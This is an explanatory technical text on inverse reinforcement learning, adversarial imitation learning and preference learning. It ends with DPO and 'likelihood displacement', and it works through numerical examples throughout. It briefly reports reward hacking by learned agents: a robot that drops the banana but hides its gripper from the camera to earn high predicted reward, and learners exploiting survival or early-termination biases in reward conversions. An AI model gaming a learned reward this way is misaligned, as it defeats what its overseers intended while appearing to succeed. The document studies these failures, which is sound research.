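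A weighted sum also can't represent a feature that makes a place bad only when another feature is absent. Rusu and colleagues tested this kind of reward in a simulated grid with coloured objects. A cell was bad if it was near an object of one colour, but good if it was also near an object of a second colour. A learner with one weight for closeness to the first colour has to compromise between the cells that the demonstrator avoided and the ones it sought out. Their method instead scores a cell by how far its features are from a learned point, measuring the distance in a curved space. It did better than the original weighted sum and a neural network, including in four new grids where they had moved the objects.

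### When the world is random

So far, we have assumed that people control where they end up. If they can slip, or traffic can block a road, the learner has to separate what they chose from what happened to them. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues did this approximately by multiplying exp(θ·f(τ)) for each trajectory by the probability of its random outcomes. They assumed that the randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

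The assumption can fail badly when an option has a small chance of a good outcome. Suppose a safe route is worth 1 point, and a shortcut has a 10% chance of being worth 5 points and is otherwise worth nothing. The shortcut is worth half a point on average, so the safe route is better. But the approximation gives the shortcut a weight of 0.1 × exp(5) + 0.9 × exp(0), about 15.7, against exp(1), about 2.7, for the safe route. It therefore predicts that people will take the shortcut 85% of the time. When people choose the safe route instead, the shortcut gets far fewer visits than predicted, and the learner lowers the weights of whatever lies along it, even if those weights were already right.

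Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey proposed a remedy in 2010, called maximum causal entropy. It measures the randomness of each decision given only what the person could know at the time. The learner works backwards from the end of the trip, where the value V is zero:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × V(s′), summed over the possible next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions a

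P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The first line averages over the outcomes before applying the exponential, which matters because people can choose an action but not its outcome. The shortcut's value is now 0.5, and the model predicts that people will take it 38% of the time. If nothing is random, these equations give the same probabilities as the original formula. In the example with three routes from A to B, V adds up the two routes beyond the fork, so each of the three routes has a probability of one third.

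Causal entropy corrects the model, but matching observed to expected counts can still lower a state's reward because of luck rather than choice. Suppose the only way to the goal is an icy path, from which people slip onto the grass 10% of the time. A person walks it once and doesn't slip. The observed count for grass is 0 and the expected count is 0.1, so the plain gradient is −0.1 and lowers the weight of grass, even though the person had no other route and did nothing to avoid the grass. Ten trips without a slip, which happen 35% of the time, would bring the weight to −1 under the standard normal prior.

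The exact gradient of the log-likelihood for a single demonstration has a third term:

observed counts − expected counts + Σ (E[F(s′)] − F(s_next))

F(s) denotes the feature counts that the model expects from state s onwards. At each step, the term takes the average of F over the states that could have come next and subtracts F for the state that actually followed. On the icy path, the average was 0.1 and the actual value was 0, so the term adds 0.1 and the gradient is zero. If the person had slipped, the first two terms would have come to +0.9 and the third to −0.9. Over many demonstrations, the lucky and unlucky steps cancel out and the plain gradient becomes accurate, so the correction matters most when a learner has very little data, such as when it infers preferences from a single state of the world.

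In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) compare fitting by maximum likelihood with an objective whose gradient is the plain difference in counts. They prove that the two are equivalent given unlimited demonstrations, and given any number of them if the environment is deterministic. In random environments, the exact likelihood may not be convex, but the plain objective still is, so a learner that follows its gradient can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Whether any method can make the best use of the data and also be practical to compute is still an open problem. Ziebart and colleagues had already mentioned in a 2008 footnote that removing the effect of luck would use finite data better but lead to a non-convex problem.

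Errors in calculating the expected visits also become errors in the learned reward, because every penalty for an unvisited place depends on those visits. Snoswell and colleagues found that the algorithms published for the original method in 2008 and 2010 compute the expected visits only approximately, and Ziebart confirmed this to them. In the 2008 version, the forward pass uses the ordinary probabilities of the random outcomes, but the distribution it is supposed to follow gives more weight to outcomes that lead to more reward.

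They derived an exact algorithm and compared it with the two older ones on FrozenLake, a small grid with 16 squares where the walker often slips. They measured error as the true reward a planner would lose by acting on the learned reward function. Given 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55.2, while the older ones had errors of 634.0 and 596.7. The comparison covers one very small environment, and all three algorithms fit the original model instead of the causal one, but it shows that the approximation can distort the reward function the learner infers.

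### What more data can't settle

Ng and Russell, who noticed that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, also proposed a way to choose among the explanations. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they required the expert's total reward to exceed that of every alternative by a margin. This rules out the all-zero function, but it treats the demonstrated behaviour as clearly the best. Ziebart and colleagues object that often no reward function makes that behaviour both optimal and much better than everything else. The grass example has this problem because its two paved routes have the same features, so no weight can give one a higher reward than the other.

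The maximum-entropy model avoids this by allowing ties and mistakes, and it shows precisely what unlimited data could reveal. Under the Boltzmann rule, every route a person can take has some probability, however small. A learner that watched forever would eventually see someone cross the grass, and it could work out the weight from how often this happened. So in the long run, the only places that stay unvisited are those nobody could have reached. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that changing the reward of such places has no effect on behaviour. The learner could therefore never find out whether the locked shed was worth a million points or minus a million.

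When people can reach a place but dislike it, observation time limits how precisely the learner can estimate that dislike. The precision of the grass weight depends on the curvature of the log-likelihood, which in this example is N × P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of a crossing. If people don't mind grass, a thousand trips give a standard error of about 0.07. If the true weight is −4, the standard error is about 0.33, and if it is −8, people cross only about once in 6,000 trips on average. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the squared error of the learned weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations, but they weight the error by this same curvature, so a large mistake about something people almost never do adds little to it.

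Another ambiguity affects places that people do visit. Take the reward function on which crossing the lawn costs 1.69 points. Now add 10 points for stepping onto the lawn and take away 10 for stepping off it. If every trip ends at the gate, anyone who steps onto the lawn also steps off, so the total for each trip is the same as before. The two reward functions predict identical behaviour. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. In general, it picks any function ψ of the state and adds

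ψ(s) − E[ψ(s′)]

to the reward for each step, where s′ is the next state and ψ is zero once the trip is over. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that potential shaping and changes to places that nobody can reach are the only changes that leave the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational person exactly the same. They extend earlier results to continuous states and actions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the original result to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), who worked in econometrics, and to Cao and colleagues (2021).

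Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates a formula that turns any observed pattern of behaviour into a reward function by taking the logarithm of each action's probability and adding a shaping term built from any function of the state. One can therefore fix the value of standing on the lawn in advance and still find a reward function that explains every trip. The paper relies on assumptions about sparsity and rank to choose among the results. A learner with a single weight for grass makes a stronger assumption, because it can't represent bonuses for stepping on and penalties for stepping off. That restriction makes its answer more definite, but the other answers would have fitted the data equally well.

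This doesn't matter if the robot only has to behave like the person in the same garden, but it does if the robot goes elsewhere. In a garden where trips can end on the lawn, a robot that had learned the shaped reward function would collect 10 points for stepping onto the grass, lose 1.69, and stop there. Adding the same constant to the reward of every trajectory changes nothing, but *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that adding it to every step is harmless only if the length of the trips is fixed or otherwise controlled. Otherwise, an extra point per step makes long detours attractive.

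The learner can resolve more of this ambiguity by watching people in several environments. If it saw someone avoid the lawn even where they could have ended their trip there, it could rule out the version with the 10-point bonus. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward will transfer to new environments if the ones observed differ enough in how actions lead from state to state, specifically if their transition matrices are linearly independent. The learner may still not know the full reward function, but what remains unknown no longer affects what it should do.

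## What changes when the alternatives are sampled, or everything undemonstrated counts as bad?

The learner has so far needed two things to work out how often people should have visited a place: a list of all the places and the probability of moving from each one to the next. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) simulated a robot arm with seven joints that had to push a peg into a hole, with a torque set for every joint 20 times a second. The learner had no list of places for the arm, because the positions of the joints vary continuously, and no probabilities, because it had no model in advance of how the peg would catch on the table. It therefore had to estimate the normaliser from a sample of trajectories.

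### Estimating the normaliser from samples

Suppose a sampler produces each trajectory τ with probability q(τ), and the learner draws M of them. Its estimate of the normaliser is

Z ≈ (1/M) × Σ exp(r(τ)) / q(τ), summed over the M sampled trajectories

This technique, called importance sampling, divides by q so that a trajectory doesn't count for more just because the sampler produces it often. In the grass example, if all three routes have zero reward, Z should be 3. If the sampler crosses the grass on 80% of its trips and takes each paved route on 10%, a crossing counts as 1.25 and a paved trip counts as 10. The average is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, and a third of it comes from the grass, as it should. Without the division, the learner would predict that people cross on 80% of trips, and it would lower the weight of grass 2.4 times too fast. Finn and colleagues found that without this correction,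 which some earlier researchers had suggested leaving out, the method failed to recover good reward functions.

The gradient is still observed counts minus expected counts, but the expected counts now come from the sample. If no sampled path crosses the grass, the estimate of Z doesn't depend on the grass weight, so even a million observed trips that avoid the grass would leave the weight at zero. With an exact normaliser and the narrow prior, 20 such trips brought it to −1.69.

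A sampler that rarely crosses makes the estimate erratic. Suppose it crosses once in 1,000 trips. About 90% of batches of 100 trips will contain no crossing and give the learner no evidence about grass. Most of the remaining batches will contain a single crossing, which gets a weight of 1,000, while each paved trip gets a weight of about 2. From such a batch, the learner predicts that people will cross on about 83% of trips.

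The best sampler would produce trajectories in proportion to exp(r), which is how the model predicts that people behave. Guided cost learning approximates this by training a policy to earn a high reward under the current reward function while staying as random as possible. The learner uses the policy's trajectories as new samples to update the reward function, then trains the policy again. If the reward for grass is too high, the policy starts to cross it, and the next update lowers the reward because the demonstrations contain no crossings. If the policy never crosses the grass, the reward there is whatever the neural network extrapolates from other places.

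When batches are small, the samples have to include the demonstrations. Otherwise the learner can keep raising the reward it assigns to what people did without raising its estimate of the normaliser, and Finn and colleagues report that this happened frequently.

With 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task, a real two-armed robot using the method placed a plate in a dish rack on 100% of attempts and poured almonds into a cup on 84.7%. An earlier method with a fixed sampler succeeded on 0% and 10%. But when the reward function learned for pouring was used to train a new policy from scratch, success fell to 34%. The paper attributes this to the reward function being "local in nature" because of where the samples came from. The robot had mostly learned what was wrong with the movements it tried.

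In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025), the learner still gets its alternatives from its own control policy. But the paper replaces the objective with an upper bound that is a plain sum, so the learner can update after each new observation instead of waiting for a whole batch.

### The learner's own behaviour as the bad examples

Guided cost learning turns out to be a form of generative adversarial network (GAN), a method best known for producing images. In a GAN, a generator produces samples, a discriminator learns to tell them from real data, and the generator learns to fool it. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved the equivalence for a discriminator of this form:

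D(τ) = (exp(r(τ))/Z) / (exp(r(τ))/Z + q(τ))

D(τ) is the estimated probability that a trajectory is a demonstration rather than one of the learner's own, when there are equal numbers of each. Training minimises the average of −log D over the demonstrations plus the average of −log(1 − D) over the learner's trajectories. The proof first shows that the value of Z that minimises this loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the normaliser. It then shows that, with that Z, the gradient for the reward function is the same as in maximum-entropy IRL. Finally, it shows that fooling the discriminator amounts to earning a high reward while staying random, which is what guided cost learning trains its sampler to do.

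The demonstrations are the positive class and the learner's behaviour is the negative class. Let D be the discriminator's probability that a trajectory is a demonstration. Differentiating the loss shows that each demonstration raises its own reward with a force of 1 − D, and each of the learner's trajectories lowers its own with a force of D. The learner's best imitations are therefore pushed down hardest, but matching demonstrations push their reward back up. Suppose a route makes up a share p of the demonstrations and a share q of the learner's trips. Once the discriminator is accurate, D is p/(p + q), and the total upward and downward forces on the route's reward both equal pq/(p + q). They cancel, so the learner is not penalised overall for imitating well.

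Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, drops the special form and uses an ordinary neural network as the discriminator. (The original paper gave high values to the learner and low ones to the expert, but most later code does the reverse, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes.) Once the learner matches the demonstrator, an ideal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere, so its output no longer indicates which behaviour is better. Finn and colleagues point out that GAIL discards the discriminator at the end and keeps only the policy. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a 2017 successor, returns to a structured discriminator but applies it to single steps, because judging whole trajectories gives high-variance estimates, according to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

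### Good behaviour in the negative class

The two forces cancel only if the discriminator has the right proportions, which it can't get from 50 demonstrations recorded by a camera. No two recordings are identical, so a powerful network can always find some difference between the person's and the learner's. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that this gets worse as the learner improves. At first the learner fails at the task, so it is correct to call its behaviour bad. Later it often succeeds, and the negative class fills up with false negatives. The discriminator still has to separate these successes from the demonstrations, and may do so by irrelevant features such as the lighting.

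A discriminator that perfectly separates the demonstrations from the learner's trajectories is no use to the learner. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes how this can happen early in training. All the learner's trajectories score 0, so the learner can't tell which were better.

Even a discriminator that finds a sensible feature may not provide a good reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tested GAIL on a table game in which players use pegs to hit a ball into a goal. The discriminator learned that experts stay close to the ball, and its score fell steadily with distance from it. Yet the trained player drifted passively to the centre, and its goal ratio was 1.14, against 1.05 for a player that copied the expert's actions. The experts also moved much more gently than the learner, so the discriminator may have relied mostly on movement size.

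### Reward 1 for the person's moves and 0 for the learner's

Soft Q imitation learning (*SQIL*; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) uses fixed rewards instead of a discriminator. Every transition in the demonstrations (a state, an action and the next state) gets a reward of 1. Every transition the learner generates gets a reward of 0, even if the learner does exactly what the person did. The learner trains on equal numbers of both and estimates the value Q of each action much as in maximum causal entropy, with later rewards discounted.

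A transition that the person and the learner both make therefore appears in the data with both rewards. If it makes up a share p of the demonstrated transitions and q of the learner's, its average reward is p/(p + q), which is also what an ideal GAIL discriminator would output. This average falls from 1 to ½ as the learner's share rises to match the person's. Transitions that the person never made still get 0, so the learner continues to get more reward for imitating. Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping once the training loss has settled.

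This is the simplest form of the closed-world assumption. If the person always took the left of two equally good paths, every step along the right one has a reward of 0, and so does every step into the pond. The calculation doesn't account for how likely the person was to take the right path if they had liked it. The right path may still get a higher Q-value than the pond, because Q includes later rewards and the path leads back to places the person visited.

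For imitation, this crude rule worked surprisingly well. In a racing game where the car started at right angles to the track, which no demonstration showed, SQIL averaged 375 points and the expert 480. GAIL scored −97, and behavioural cloning, which copies the person's action in each state, scored −45. But SQIL's performance depended on where the undemonstrated moves came from. In a spacecraft-landing game, it succeeded 89% of the time from unfamiliar starting positions. The rate fell to 47% when a random policy supplied the zero-reward transitions, and to 12% without any. Reddy and colleagues used only three to five random seeds, and they do not claim to recover what the person wanted.

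*SR-Reward* (2025) learns a reward from the demonstrations without using the learner's behaviour as negative examples. Its reward estimates fall with distance from the demonstrations, so a near miss is penalised less than a large departure. But distance doesn't imply dislike, and an excellent route far from anything the person tried would get a low estimate.

### Treating undemonstrated behaviour as a mixture

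Xu and Denil propose a different correction. They treat the learner's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of good and bad, and use positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which trains a classifier on positive examples and unlabelled ones.

Let η be the share of the mixture that is good. With labels for everything, the loss would be

η × E_good[−log D] + (1 − η) × E_bad[−log(1 − D)]

where E_good and E_bad are averages over good and bad behaviour. The learner has no set of bad behaviour to average over. But the mixture consists of η parts good and 1 − η parts bad, so it can take the average over the mixture and subtract the good part, using the demonstrations to stand for it:

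(1 − η) × E_bad[−log(1 − D)] = E_mix[−log(1 − D)] − η × E_demo[−log(1 − D)]

The left side can't be negative, but with finite data and a flexible network the right side can, and the network would exploit this. Xu and Denil therefore use a version with a floor. Leaving out a small slack term, their loss is

η × E_demo[−log D] + max(0, E_mix[−log(1 − D)] − η × E_demo[−log(1 − D)])

Suppose a person always takes the same path to the gate. The learner takes that path on half its trips, crosses a carpet the person dislikes on 30%, and uses a second, equally good path on 20%. Minimising each loss separately for each route gives these scores:

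| Route | Share of demonstrations | Share of learner's trips | Score from an ordinary discriminator | Score from PU learning with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated path | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 1 |
| Carpet | 0% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Second path | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 |

PU learning no longer penalises the learner for doing what the person did. It doesn't help the second path, though, because the method assumes the demonstrations represent all good behaviour, and they don't include that path. Setting η to 0.7, the true share of good trips, doesn't fix this, because the loss then reaches its minimum with any scores for the second path and the carpet, as long as the demonstrated path scores close enough to 1. Xu and Denil acknowledge that which unlabelled examples count as good depends on how the network tends to generalise. So PU learning can recognise a success that resembles a demonstration,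 but it has no basis for recognising a good option unlike anything the person did.

Their experiments used three simulated tasks: walking on two legs, lifting a toy banana with a robot arm, and stacking one block on another. They provided 50 demonstrations for each of the first two tasks and 200 for stacking, and the discriminators saw only camera images. All the methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, the original GAIL overfitted from the start and learned nothing useful. PU learning came close to the expert, and did so faster than a version of GAIL strengthened with distorted images. At stacking, even the strengthened GAIL began to overfit after 10 million steps. PU learning beat it by a wide margin but fell short of the expert.

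They also checked whether false negatives were the cause. On the lifting task, they tested each discriminator on expert demonstrations it hadn't trained on. As training went on, GAIL's discriminator classified a smaller share of these as successes, but it still classified the ones it had trained on correctly, so it was memorising them. The PU discriminator classified 100% of the demonstrations in both sets as successes, and almost none of a set of failures.

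The main weakness is that η has to be tuned. For lifting, the discriminator classified everything as a failure when η was too low and everything as a success when it was too high. A search over settings gave 0.25 for walking, 0.5 for lifting and 0.7 for stacking. The right value should also rise as the learner improves, but the experiments kept it fixed. In a simulator, a researcher can tune η by checking how well the robot does, but somebody who needs to learn a reward function because they can't write one down may have no such check.

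The same work shows what can happen when a state's absence from the training data is ignored. The researchers trained another reward model on states with known rewards and let a robot maximise the predicted reward in all other states. The robot dropped the banana but kept its gripper out of the camera's view, where the model predicted a high reward. Adding a discriminator that treated all the robot's own states as unreliable made the predictions too low instead. PU learning, which treated them as a mixture of reliable and unreliable, gave the smallest errors.

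Since these 2019 results, researchers have reused the idea in other settings. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applied the same loss to recorded data with η fixed at 0.5 throughout. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) also uses PU learning, on the grounds that counting all unlabelled data as negative "introduces systematic bias". *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) supplements an unlabelled mixture with demonstrations known to be undesirable, so the learner doesn't have to rely only on absence to infer what is bad.

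### When stopping early pays

Labelling the learner's behaviour correctly still doesn't guarantee a good reward, because the discriminator's score has to be converted into one. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual conversions favour long or short trips whatever the demonstrations contain. GAIL often uses −log(1 − D), which is never negative. Ending a trip amounts to getting zero reward from then on, so the learner has a reason to keep going.

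In their example, a person walks from A to B and on to the goal. The learner instead walks from A to B, back to A, to B again and then to the goal. An ideal discriminator gives the step from A to B a score of ½, the step to the goal ⅔ and the step back 0. With natural logarithms, these become rewards of 0.69, 1.10 and 0. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the person's route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44. The discriminator correctly gives the step back the lowest possible score, because the person never took it. But the reward for that step is 0, which is no less than the learner gets after it has finished, so the step's absence from the person's route doesn't deter the learner from taking it.

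The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot with a discriminator that had learned nothing and output 0.5 for everything. The robot reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, because it received the same positive reward for every step and so earned more the longer it stayed upright.

The opposite conversion, log D, is never positive, so the learner does best by ending the trip quickly. AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Early in training, however, the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner's behaviour from the person's, so most rewards are negative and the learner often ends the trip instead of imitating the person.

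Kostrikov and colleagues add a "finished" state to the end of every trip, both the person's and the learner's, and have the discriminator learn a reward for it. If people finish promptly, finishing gets a high reward. In two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push blocks as quickly as possible, GAIL failed completely without this change, even with 600 human demonstrations, while their method soon learned to imitate the people. The problem hasn't gone away, though. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) found that AIRL's conversion did poorly on a set of simple video games, probably because its mostly negative rewards encouraged the learner to end games early.

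### One expert answer among many

Researchers now apply adversarial imitation to language models. Zeng and colleagues describe training a reward model to distinguish expert answers from the language model's, while the language model learns to write answers that match the experts'. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) uses a similar method for reasoning problems, with a critic that also learns to reason before judging.

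False negatives are easy to produce here, since a question may have thousands of good answers and the expert wrote only one. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids many of them by counting the model's answer as positive if it reaches the same result as the expert's. The negatives are answers with a different result and altered versions of the expert's own answers. This method needs a result that a program can compare. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) notes that three other methods that update the reward model alongside the language model also depend on knowing which answers are correct. An email apologising to a professor has no final result to compare, so a method like this can't tell whether an undemonstrated version is worse or just different.

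## What does a rejected completion teach, and what of the completions nobody compared?

A single expert answer doesn't show whether a different answer is worse. A rater who picks one of two emails to the professor shows which of those two is worse, but a language model could write an enormous number of others.

### A rejection fixes only a difference

The usual model of such a choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It is the Boltzmann choice rule with two options and β set to 1. If y_w is the chosen completion for a prompt x and y_l is the rejected one (w and l stand for winner and loser), then

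P(y_w beats y_l) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / (exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(t) is short for 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

A completion with reward 5 therefore beats one with reward 4 in 73.1% of comparisons, and a completion with reward −4 beats one with reward −5 equally often. The raters' answers look the same for both pairs, so a rejected completion may be excellent and a chosen one may be bad.

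A reward model, a neural network that predicts rewards, is trained to minimise −log P(y_w beats y_l) over all the comparisons, where y_w is the chosen completion and y_l is the rejected one. If the model gives the rater's choice a probability of p, training on that comparison raises the chosen completion's reward and lowers the rejected one's, both in proportion to 1 − p. The rejected completion's reward is lowered even if the completion is good.

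Further comparisons can correct the impression. Suppose a polite email loses to a warmer one 73% of the time but beats a rude one 99.3% of the time. Its score must then be about one point below the warm email's and five above the rude one's.

### Near-ties, noisy raters and the source of the rejected text

Many comparisons are close to ties. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which different language models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 picks the better answer. In one pair, the chosen and rejected answers are both "Female." In another, GPT-4 picked "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" over "Dan got coke out of the cooler."

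If two completions differ by 0.1 points, the better one wins 52.5% of the time. Telling this reliably from a coin toss would take about 1,600 comparisons of the same pair, but the dataset records a near-tie in the same form as a clear win. A pair that a rater judged only once has no finite best-fitting difference, just as the grass that nobody crossed had no finite best-fitting weight.

Careless raters make it harder to estimate how much better one completion is than another. Suppose raters prefer one completion 60% of the time. If they follow the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in reward is 0.41 points. But if 80% of the answers are random and the rest always favour the better completion, the split is also 60 to 40, and the difference could be huge. The assumed error rate matters just as much when raters nearly agree. If 19 out of 20 prefer the same completion, the difference is 2.9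 points under the plain Bradley–Terry model. But if we assume that 10% of answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues did, expected agreement is at most 95%, so the best-fitting difference is infinite.

The source of the rejected text affects which features the learner can separate. If all the rejected emails come from an old model that writes short, blunt replies, and all the chosen ones come from a newer model that writes long, polite ones, then "longer is better" fits the comparisons as well as "politer is better". Drawing both completions from the model in training partly avoids this problem, since they then share a style and the comparison concerns mistakes that this model makes. But the two completions are also more likely to be nearly tied.

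### How the normaliser drops out of DPO

In the original form of RLHF, developers train a reward model on the comparisons and then train the language model to earn a high reward. They also penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce good answers. The objective for each prompt is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β_DPO × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

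where π is the language model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) over the completions that π writes. Setting the derivative for each completion to zero, as Ziebart and colleagues did for routes, gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β_DPO) / Z(x)

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y′ | x) × exp(r(x, y′)/β_DPO), summed over every possible completion y′

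The sum in Z(x) covers far too many texts to compute. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, found a way to do without it. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, retrace the steps. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the language model:

r(x, y) = β_DPO × log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β_DPO × log Z(x)

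The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β_DPO × log Z(x), which cancels. Writing r̂(y) for the first term on the right, the DPO loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l))

and its gradient is

∇L = −β_DPO × σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) × (∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x))

Training moves against this gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen completion up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)) is ½ at the start, when π and π_ref are the same, and shrinks as r̂(y_w) rises further above r̂(y_l). The only normaliser left is the one inside σ, which sums over just these two completions.

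The effect on unlisted completions is easiest to see in a model with a separate adjustable score for each completion and probabilities proportional to exp(score). Supervised training on the chosen completion changes each score in proportion to its observed count minus its expected count, as maximum-entropy IRL does for places. DPO subtracts the corresponding gradient for the rejected completion. The expected counts are the same in both gradients, so they cancel, and the scores of unlisted completions don't change.

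| Completion | Current probability | Change in score from supervised training on the chosen completion | Change in score from DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.20 | +0.80 | +1 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | −0.30 | −1 |
| Unlisted, good | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Unlisted, gibberish | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

(The changes omit the step size and the common factor in the DPO gradient.) Supervised training lowers the score of every answer that the model gave probability to but the data didn't contain, including the good unlisted answer. DPO's gradient has no term that does this, so the good answer keeps its score, but so does the gibberish.

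*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) go further and state that a DPO step leaves the probability of an unlisted completion unchanged. This holds for the scores in the table, but it can't hold exactly for probabilities, which have to add up to one. Suppose the chosen completion starts at 10%, the rejected one at 40% and everything else at 50%. If a step raises the chosen completion's score by half a point and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, the probabilities become 18%, 27% and 55%. The unlisted completions gain five percentage points even though the loss has no term for them.

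The loss places almost no limit on this. Here are two models trained from the same reference model:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | All unlisted completions | Chosen ÷ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 10 |
| B | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.989 | 10 |

The only thing about a model that affects the loss is the ratio in the last column, so both models have the same loss. If the reference model gave the two completions equal probability and β_DPO is 0.1, that loss is 0.585. But model A usually writes the answer the rater chose, while 98.9% of the time model B writes something nobody has judged. Kim and colleagues prove this more generally. If a model minimises the loss, it still does after one multiplies the probabilities of all the listed completions for a prompt by the same factor and distributes the remaining probability over the unlisted ones in any way.

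The penalty for leaving the reference model was supposed to prevent this, since it covers every completion. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the same DPO loss results from a different starting problem, in which the penalty covers only the listed completions. In that problem, moving probability to unlisted text costs nothing. Let r_max be the highest reward of any unlisted completion. If no listed completion has a higher reward, the solution gives each listed one a probability that satisfies

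log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = (r(x, y) − r_max)/β_DPO − 1

Even a chosen completion as good as the best unlisted one ends up at exp(−1), or 37%, of its original probability. One whose reward is β_DPO lower ends up at 14%. The proof shows only that nothing in the loss favours the intended problem over the one with this solution, not that training arrives at this solution.

The two-stage procedure has a partial safeguard. During training, the language model writes new completions and the reward model scores them, so gibberish can get a low reward even if no rater ever saw it. How well this works depends on how well the reward model generalises. DPO in its basic form does not use such new completions, so it lacks this safeguard.

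### Why training can make the chosen completion less likely

In a model with a separate score for each completion, training on one comparison could never make the chosen completion less likely, because no other score rises. A real language model computes the probabilities of all completions from the same parameters, so changing one changes the others. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of log π(y_w | x) and log π(y_l | x) with respect to those parameters. A small step of DPO has the direction g_w − g_l, and with step size η it changes the log-probability of the chosen completion by about

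η × (g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l)

The first product measures how much the update directly raises the chosen completion's log-probability. The second measures how much lowering the rejected completion also lowers the chosen one. If the second is larger, the chosen completion becomes less likely. The loss still falls, because the gap between the two log-probabilities grows by η × |g_w − g_l|², which is never negative.

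This kind of overlap is common. On UltraFeedback's test set, Yang and colleagues found that g_w·g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs in a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. One would expect this of texts as similar as the two sentences about Dan and the coke.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the name "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen completions even as the loss goes down. Other completions gain the lost probability. They call the displacement benign if those completions are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

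A small model with one adjustable number, h, shows how a catastrophic case can arise. It can answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and it represents these words as 1, −1 and −2, according to how much agreement each expresses. A word's score is h times its number, plus a constant for how common the word is. The rater prefers "No" to "Never", so training moves h in the direction −1 − (−2) = +1, towards agreement.

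| Change in h | "Yes" | "No" (chosen) | "Never" (rejected) | "No" ÷ "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 85% | 5% | 17 |
| +1 | 46.0% | 52.9% | 1.1% | 46 |
| +2 | 86.4% | 13.5% | 0.1% | 126 |

The margin of "No" over "Never" keeps growing, so the loss falls at every step, but the model now answers "Yes", which the rater never compared with anything.

Language models use thousands of numbers for each word, and training also changes the representations of the words, but Razin and colleagues still found the same pattern in three models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, which contained a statement to agree or disagree with, and a single pair of one-word answers. They repeated this for ten prompts and averaged the results. When "No" was chosen over "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained.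 When "Sure" was chosen over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No", "Never" and "Maybe" gained. The chosen answer could also lose probability when the two answers were opposites. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this displacement was benign because the gains went to other ways of writing "yes".

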